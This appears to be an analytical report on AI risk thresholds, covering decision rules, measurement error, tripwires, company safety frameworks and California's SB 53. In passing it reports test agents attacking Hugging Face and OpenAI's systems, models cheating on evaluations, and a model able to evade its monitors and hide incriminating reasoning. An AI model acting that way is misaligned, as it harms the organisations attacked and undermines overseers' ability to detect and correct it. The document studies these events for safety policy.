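Three days after OpenAI's announcement, CSET executive director Helen Toner said that OpenAI should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The August reports supplied many of them, but Wijk and colleagues worked under tight limits. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI chose which dates they could study, provided the data, and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that the text explains any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

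Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One analysis agent failed to make clear that an action was malicious. The team saw no sign that the model had lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

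The agreed scope left out the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. It also left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Cotra's forecast depends heavily on those last three questions.

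## Where to set the bar, and what a wrong setting costs

Companies and governments have to decide when to act before anybody can answer questions like these, so they will sometimes get it wrong. If the bar is too high, safeguards come too late. If it is too low, developers of harmless systems spend time and money on unnecessary safeguards, everyone else waits longer for useful products, and people may ignore the next alarm. Critics of the 2024 claim that AI had crossed a self-replication red line saw it as a premature alarm.

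Lowering the bar makes late alarms less common and false alarms more common, and raising it does the reverse. Only better measurement reduces both errors. People also have to respond to an alarm, and OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the alert of 27 June.

### When to act

The right bar depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous and F the cost of a false alarm. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse things turn out than if people had acted. Acting wastes F if the system is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Waiting costs M if the system is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

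p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm costs $50 million and a miss costs $1 billion. Because a miss costs 20 times as much, the bar for acting is a 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%, chance of danger. At a 3% chance, acting has an expected cost of $48.5 million and waiting $30 million, so waiting is better. At 10%, acting costs $45 million and waiting $100 million, so acting is better.

When the chance of danger is just above 5%, about 19 alarms in 20 will be false, even if everybody has judged the odds correctly. A company that follows the rule will therefore often look as if it overreacted. If that makes people less likely to respond to the next alarm, the lost trust is part of the harm done by a false alarm, and the bar should be somewhat higher.

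The rule also needs figures that people dispute. Regulators disagree widely even about familiar dangers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. AI has a much shorter safety record than those industries, so there is less evidence to narrow the range.

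The harm from a wrong setting also falls on different people. Suppose a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and a developer bears all the harm of a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm of a miss. The developer then loses only twice as much from a miss as from a false alarm, so it is in its own interest to wait until the chance of danger passes 33%. This is a good reason to have regulators set the bar, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. But a regulator can set the bar too low, since voters are more likely to blame it for a disaster than for a medicine delayed by two years.

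Finally, people may disagree about p. In the 2023 forecasting project, the worried group estimated a 25% chance of AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, while the sceptics estimated 1%. If those had been estimates of danger, a 5% bar would have meant action by the worried group's estimate and waiting by the sceptics'.

### How early the alarm must sound

Safeguards take time to build, so the alarm has to sound before a system is dangerous. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every D months, and safeguards take L months to build, the alarm must sound when agents reach this fraction of the dangerous level:

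2^(−L ÷ D)

If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four months and safeguards take eight months to build, that length will quadruple while people build them. The threshold for starting work on safeguards must therefore be a quarter of the dangerous task length.

A doubling time of four months is close to the current figure but may be slightly too long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Progress sped up, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a later METR estimate of 129 days for models since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months now. The forum post *METR time horizons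 now 10x year* had predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of one by November.

| Doubling time | Alarm level if safeguards take 8 months | Alarm level if safeguards take 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 45% of the dangerous level | 9% |
| 4 months | 25% | 1.6% |
| 3.6 months | 21% | 1% |

The time needed to prepare safeguards matters even more than the doubling time. Eight months may be enough to add monitoring or tighten access, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* estimates that most of the safety practices it discusses need more than two years of preparation.

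Suppose the dangerous level is a task that takes a human expert 192 working hours, the one-month figure Ee and colleagues used to represent a long hacking campaign. At the current pace of progress, the alarm for safeguards that take eight months to prepare should sound when AI can complete tasks of about 41 hours. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so on these assumptions that alarm is due now. The alarm for safeguards that take two years should have sounded at just under two hours, a level GPT-5 had already passed in August 2025, when its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

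The formula assumes smooth progress, but capability can jump when a new model is released. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours, roughly two and a half times that of Opus 4.5. A jump of that size could take the best model from 24% of the dangerous level, just below the alarm, to 60%. With a doubling time of four months, models would then reach the dangerous level in about three months, while the safeguards take eight months to build.

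Forecasts do not reliably make up for this. In January 2026, Cotra's forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year had a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40, as recorded in Planned Obsolescence. Models reached 40 hours, a full working week, more than a month before the year ended.

A developer can restrict access to its own model, but nobody can restrict access to a similar model once it is free to download, so defenders outside the AI companies have to be ready by then. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models perform about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. At the current gap, if hospitals and power companies need eight months to improve their defences, they have to start one to four months before the first closed model becomes dangerous.

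### Whether "a quarter of the dangerous level" means anything

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI ability has no proper unit. One extra degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat, but an extra benchmark point or hour of task length does not always represent the same improvement. On this view, a model with a quarter of the dangerous task length does not have a quarter of the dangerous ability.

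This is correct, but the calculation still holds, because "a quarter" is shorthand for "eight months earlier on the current trend". Using another scale would change the fraction but not the date. The calculation does require the trend to continue. It also requires a known point on the scale where danger begins, which is much harder to obtain.

A threshold based on benchmarks may be badly placed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If danger depends on how agents perform in messy real work, an alarm based on the benchmark could go off about a year and a half too early.

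The error is probably smaller for intrusion, because the steps of an intrusion are usually easier to check than real work at AI companies, which often requires judgement. A long campaign against alert defenders would require more judgement, so Naam's objection is stronger there.

### Errors in measurement

An alarm also depends on measuring the system correctly, and weak elicitation can make a model seem less capable than it is. METR chooses a harness and fixes avoidable failures on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, while attackers can spend months on a model.

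Models can also recognise a test and behave differently. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose (sandbagging), but also found many cases of cheating, which raises scores. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, although this check relies on the developer's honesty.

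Scores are noisy even when a model performs as well as it can. METR estimates a task's difficulty by averaging the times of the people who completed it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to account for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Counting the failures raised models' time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

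The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally does not change the trend, but an alarm depends on the level as well. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to nearly five months, which is more than half the time available for safeguards that take eight months.

Long tasks make this harder. In May 2026, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It has since added longer tasks, but the full title of its November update says relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

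A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model could therefore be fully reliable at one dangerous task while its average score stayed below the bar.

### A threshold inside the error range

Anthropic faced this problem in November 2026 with its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in AI research. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a company meets this threshold when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up.

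Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it already had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's estimate as roughly a doubling of the pace, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. The bar is in the middle of that range, so we can't tell from the measurement whether Anthropic or Cotra is right.

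The cause is uncertain as well. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI was probably behind much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

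The decision rule could avoid this dispute because it doesn't require proof that a company has crossed the bar. If crossing it is dangerous and a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should act once there is about a 5% chance that it has crossed. If METR's interval kept the same proportions, its upper end would reach 2 when the central estimate was about 1.3. On these assumptions, Anthropic should have acted at around that point, well before the argument over whether the true figure had reached 2.

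### Safety margins

The usual way to allow for measurement error is to set the bar below the level that seems dangerous. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse. Some regulators already do this. Under a Dutch nuclear rule, an accident that would kill ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, want margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. They also want each capability threshold to have a matching safeguard threshold. When a model reached the first, the company would have to show that its protections had reached the second, and pause if it could not. This prevents a company from identifying a dangerous capability on time but responding inadequately. But a company can't calculate either threshold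 without first deciding how much risk it will accept, and all 12 companies in the review scored below 25% on defining that level of risk.

Margins can easily become too large. An alarm at a quarter of the dangerous level allows for eight months of building. Dividing by 2.3 for measurement error lowers the alarm to 11% of the dangerous level, and dividing by another 2.5 for a sudden jump between models lowers it to about 4%. If the dangerous level is a 192-hour task, the alarm would be set at just over eight hours, which Opus 4.6 passed in February 2026. The worst cases are unlikely to all happen at once, so a company that multiplies the margins together will get many false alarms. Testing more often would work better because it reduces the need for a margin.

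### Karnofsky's tripwires

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) offers a method for choosing which capabilities should serve as tripwires. If a model has a tripwire capability, the company promises to have certain safeguards in place and to delay the model if necessary. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains that conditional promises are appealing because the best models of the time probably could not help many more people build catastrophic weapons, but it was hard to know whether later ones would.

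A good tripwire meets five criteria. The capability it describes is part of a plausible account of how harm would happen, and could appear fairly soon. The safeguards it calls for are difficult to implement, because a company should adopt easy ones right away. The description is clear enough to guide a test. The possible damage is very large, with either a "nontrivial" chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a "substantial" chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

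Those two standards fit the decision rule well. If a false alarm cost $1 billion, a company following the rule would act above a 1% chance of the larger catastrophe and above a 9% chance of the smaller one. But Karnofsky doesn't give percentages, so two companies could interpret "substantial" very differently.

The paper proposes six tripwires:

- advising a non-expert well enough to produce and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
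- helping moderately resourced states develop far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- raising a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws
- automating AI research or greatly speeding it up

Karnofsky's list of tripwires includes neither autonomous intrusion nor self-sustaining agents. The two hacking tripwires are about how much AI helps people, so an agent that attacked a company without being told to could fall outside both. Karnofsky also thinks the case that hacking could do very high damage is weaker than the case for some of the other risks. The paper mentions planning, coordination and evasion of oversight as possible additions, and the events of July 2026 are a good reason to add them.

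Karnofsky's most useful idea is the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anybody could run within about a year. For state-level hacking, experts would use the AI to attack organisations that had agreed to it. Such tests are slow and expensive, so companies would normally use cheaper ones that any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass. The company can stop testing if a model fails one of these, and moves to a harder test if it passes. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in practice, but no better test would be available, so Karnofsky would have the company assume a strong possibility of danger and act.

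Failing a simple test can rule out a dangerous capability only if the skill it tests is a prerequisite for that capability. AI systems often do hard things while failing at things people find easy, so a model might fail the simple test and still be dangerous.

Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through that marriage, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. The scheme lets companies continue until they reach a tripwire, which suits them, but it also involves promising costly delays.

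### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A tripwire is a capability threshold, because it depends on what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues contrast this with a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. Under American aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. An AI risk threshold might limit how much a model could add to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack.

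In the earlier formula for expected harm, N × P × h, a capability threshold mainly concerns P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, while a risk threshold concerns the whole product. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that only vetted customers could use before, the number of attempts may rise a thousandfold, but no capability threshold is crossed because the model's abilities haven't changed. Koessler and colleagues also see the opposite problem, that companies' thresholds can be too restrictive because companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause great harm without asking how likely that is.

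Risk thresholds also allow dangers to be added together. If a company accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe under each of Karnofsky's six tripwires, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 6%. Each risk could look acceptable even though the total exceeded a 5% limit. American regulators once set separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch, but later replaced them with one limit for all three combined.

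The weakness of risk thresholds is that someone has to estimate the risk. There have been few serious AI incidents to learn from, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to estimate low. An estimate also leaves out any risk that nobody imagined. Before July 2026, for example, someone would have had to imagine test agents attacking Hugging Face to learn about a grader that did not exist. With a capability threshold, someone only has to notice that the agents could break in, without foreseeing why they would.

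Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both. A company or, ideally, a regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Experts then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and those become the capability thresholds for day-to-day use. This is the best available scheme because it gives a reason for where each threshold is set without making every decision depend on an unreliable estimate of risk. It would also replace Karnofsky's "nontrivial" and "substantial" with numbers that people could challenge.

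### Early warning tests and graded bars

An early warning test is one that models should pass some time before they become dangerous. It fails if models jump straight from hopeless to perfect scores. This happened on the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range, which Kovacs (2026) covered under the headline *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. A threshold set at a 50% success rate would have given no warning, and a perfect score doesn't show how much further the models could have gone. Tests that count completed steps give more notice, because they show progress before a model finishes the whole task.

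Early warning tests produce many false alarms by design, so the response to them should be cheap. This is the main argument for several graded bars instead of one. The decision rule gives each response its own bar, as in this illustration:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm, as a share of the cost of a miss | Act above this chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Run harder tests and tell the regulator | 1/1,000 | 0.1% |
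| Tighten security and monitoring | 1/100 | 1% |
| Delay the release | 1/20 | 5% |
| Stop development | 1/4 | 20% |

The figures hold only if each response would prevent the harm entirely. If tighter security prevented only half of it, the bar for that response would be about 2%. Harder tests don't prevent harm by themselves, so they are worth running only if somebody acts on the results.

Other industries use more than one risk threshold. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries, companies whose risk falls between two such thresholds must reduce it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find this standard vague and blame it for excessive caution.

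Graded thresholds reduce the harm from both false alarms and late ones. A false alarm at the lowest level does little harm, and a late alarm at the highest level does less if earlier alarms have already led to better security. However, graded thresholds also give a company more opportunities to argue about which level it has reached, and it may carry out the easier responses while putting off the harder ones.

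### Whether thresholds mislead

Some people object to thresholds altogether because risk rises gradually. A model that succeeds in 49% of attempted break-ins is almost as dangerous as one that succeeds in 51%, but a 50% threshold treats them very differently. Companies may become less careful when a model is below the threshold, or adjust the model or the test to stay just under it. Benchmark scores can also mislead. *General capability* points out that a small increase in a score could reflect a large gain in real ability, or the reverse, although a higher score is still some evidence that a model is better.

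*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* takes a middle position. It describes two levels of AI involvement in research, but uses them to communicate about progress, not to trigger action. It proposes strengthening safeguards step by step as capabilities grow.

This makes sense for safeguards that can grow in small steps, such as the number of people who review an agent's work. Other decisions are all or nothing. A company either releases a model or doesn't, and it can't take back weights it has published. These decisions need a threshold even if the risk doesn't jump at that point, just as drivers need a legal alcohol limit even though the risk of a crash rises smoothly with the amount they drink.

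Choosing a trigger in advance also makes it harder to keep postponing safeguards. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents' task length grows by about 21% a month, which may seem too small a change in any given month to justify an expensive safeguard. Koessler and colleagues add that companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable, which is harder if they have already said how much risk would be too much. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, warns that many risks that have not yet emerged could do so quickly, which is another reason not to rely on gradual adjustment.

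The objection is also stronger for intrusion than for self-sustaining agents. The expected number of break-ins rises in proportion to an agent's success rate, so no single rate marks the start of the danger. Self-copying agents do have a tipping point, the success rate above which they make copies faster than people remove them.

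## Thresholds in company policies and in law

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold at that tipping point. In their first policies, both companies treated self-replication as a reason for stronger safeguards, but both have since removed it from the list of capabilities that require those safeguards. OpenAI has kept a threshold for hacking, and in September 2026 it announced that one of its models had reached the top level.

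### How the policies word their thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for automated research. It has none for hacking, even though a Claude model was the first to finish one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks. Anthropic says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritizes, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and that the company handles other risks elsewhere.

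The sabotage threshold is the closest to an autonomy threshold. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. This fits a misbehaving agent inside an AI company well, but it probably excludes an agent that had escaped and was paying for its own servers, because nobody would be relying on it.

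OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The second of these resembles the unaided campaign at the top of the scale of intrusions described earlier.

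OpenAI's Critical level for AI research requires either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace, or models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A company could therefore reach Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the level for hacking if its help with high-impact attacks would add severe expected harm. This definition mixes capability with risk, since expected harm also depends on how many people attempt such attacks. A model reaches the level for autonomy if it is so good at scheming and stealth that Google cannot rule out that it will seriously undermine human control.

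| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No threshold | Automated attacks (High); unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or new kinds of attack from a general goal (Critical) | Enough help with major attacks to add severe expected harm |
| Autonomy | Sabotage by trusted AI systems; automated research | Self-improvement | Undermining human control; automated or accelerated AI research |
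| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |
| What follows | Published risk analysis and planned safeguards; a promised delay only in some circumstances | Safeguards before release (High) or during development too (Critical) | A response plan, and approval of the safeguards before release |

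All three companies judge their own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive approves each risk report, which then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Both must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger from other companies' AI. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies they reviewed don't make clear who has the final say or a veto.

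The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

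Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may set the pace of development. This is a real problem, but the escape clause makes the threshold much less useful to outsiders, who can no longer infer that anything will stop when the threshold is crossed. Under a similar clause, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than that developer and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

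### The "cannot rule out" rule

A company also needs a rule for cases where it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and safeguards against weapons-related misuse, known as ASL-3. According to its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but unlike with every earlier model, it could not clearly rule this out.

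Under this rule, anyone who wants to release a model without the extra safeguards has to show that it is safe enough. Anthropic had adopted that burden of proof in October 2024, when it began to require "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from" its thresholds. Weak or ambiguous tests then lead to more protection, whereas they would lead to less under a rule that required proof of danger. The rule also gives a company a reason to improve its tests, because it can avoid the extra safeguards only by producing better evidence.

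OpenAI has used the same approach. The share of problems its models solved in a hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach the High level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI tightened security at once instead of waiting for the rating to be confirmed, which took another 25 days.

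The rule's weakness is that it gives no number for how much doubt is enough. Nobody can rule out a one-in-a-million chance, so somebody has to decide where to draw the line, and the doubt remains as models improve. In its policy log for February 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked.

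Anthropic sensibly published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had promised such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it didn't have to decide first whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

But the policy that Anthropic introduced two weeks later has a different burden of proof for research. The current version treats the threshold as met "if we determine" that AI could replace the researchers or has dramatically accelerated progress. METR's measurement was too imprecise to settle the November dispute described earlier, so the outcome depends on this wording. Anthropic would have had to act as though it had crossed the threshold under "cannot rule out", but could say that it might cross it soon under "if we determine".

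### OpenAI's first Critical model

Astra was the first real test of a top-level threshold. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in part of the training of the company's latest models and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework. The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards.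 OpenAI released the model two days later.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on the meaning of "halt". It stopped some work but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and it rated Astra using the 2025 wording rather than an updated framework. But the delays were expensive, so this episode is the best evidence so far that a threshold can change what a company does. The threshold's effect is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face intrusion, which had happened only weeks before and prompted the two-week pause.

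OpenAI seems to have applied the threshold cautiously. The threshold requires a model to defeat "many" hardened critical systems, but the evidence OpenAI published covered only two. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and had turned them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could have argued against the rating on the grounds that two systems are not "many".

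The safeguards are harder to judge. In tests that used tricks to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, eight attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of getting past the refusals. This is not the chance of a successful attack, because an attacker would also have to get past other filters and monitors.

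OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement on the behaviour that led to the July intrusion. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. OpenAI relies on those monitors as its second line of defence against misbehaviour.

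In April 2025, the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking "sounds extremely high". Astra reached it less than 17 months later. By November 2026, OpenAI had also given the Critical rating to GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of its two newest models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

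### How self-replication lost its threshold

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that reached the replication threshold would have triggered the ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic changed this trigger to a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer apply them automatically. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, has no replication threshold.

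Anthropic explained the 2024 change by saying it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered" did not call for ASL-3.

OpenAI's 2023 replication threshold was part of a category called model autonomy, which OpenAI split into three in April 2025. Self-improvement remained a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards. Long-range autonomy and "autonomous replication and adaptation" became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) presented replication as one of several new categories, which is accurate for the label but obscures the earlier replication threshold.

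OpenAI tracks a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger counts as "severe" if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause damage that runs into hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said its account of how replication would cause such harm was not yet mature enough.

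The research category is also narrower than its name suggests, because it covers agents that survive, copy themselves, resist shutdown, obtain resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm only if they do this without using any capability OpenAI tracks elsewhere. An agent that spread by hacking would therefore come under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but hacking is one of the most likely ways for an agent to spread, and the cybersecurity thresholds don't cover whether it can keep itself running afterwards.

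OpenAI has said that it may turn replication into a tracked category. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still assesses the same three.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first framework, in May 2024, had a level for models that could independently acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The second version, in February 2025, dropped that level and added a section on models that might deceive the people overseeing them.

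### Whether companies move the bar as models approach it

Critics accuse AI companies of raising or removing thresholds when their models get close to them. The timing is consistent with this accusation, since all three companies dropped self-replication as a trigger between October 2024 and April 2025, while models' scores on the UK government's replication tests were rising steeply.

The companies' reasons are still partly convincing. The laboratory results of 2026 support Anthropic's view that the 2023 threshold was too low, since models can now copy themselves to easy targets and no known population of rogue agents has followed. The obvious remedy was to raise the threshold, for example to an agent that can pay for its own servers and replace lost copies, but none of the three companies did so. OpenAI's claim that the threat was poorly understood is a good reason to do research, but OpenAI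 could have kept a provisional threshold in the meantime.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research supports the charge more strongly, because the company changed the wording twice in 2026 as its models came closer to it. The February version could be read to mean either that AI had doubled researchers' productivity or that it had doubled the rate of progress. In April, Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is harder to meet because doubling the work put in doesn't necessarily double the results. In July, it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

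Anthropic explained the July change by saying that the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is no sign of that. This is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but both changes made the threshold harder to reach. Four months after the second change, Anthropic told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently. Crossing it places a burden on Anthropic, because an outside reviewer must then examine any risk report from which the company has removed important information.

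Some revisions have instead lowered thresholds, as OpenAI did in 2025 with its Critical threshold for hacking. Astra reached the lowered threshold by finding previously unknown flaws, which might not have been enough to reach the earlier one.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless companies publish a log of changes with reasons. Anthropic publishes such a log, which makes the argument above possible.

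Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the revisions in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He notes that the company could always rewrite the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, so people who thought Anthropic had bound itself were mistaken. This is a defense against the accusation that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also confirms that a voluntary threshold lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it.

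### What the law uses

According to GovAI, company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers mostly let companies set their own capability thresholds, but wrote their own definitions of harm and incidents.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk.

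The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
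- evade the control of its developer or user

The second covers autonomous intrusion and the third covers escape. California's damage threshold is far below OpenAI's, which is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so an attack that caused $5 billion in damage would be catastrophic under California law but not "severe" under OpenAI's framework.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The second is death or injury caused by tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and the third is death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count. Developers must report an incident to the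 state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

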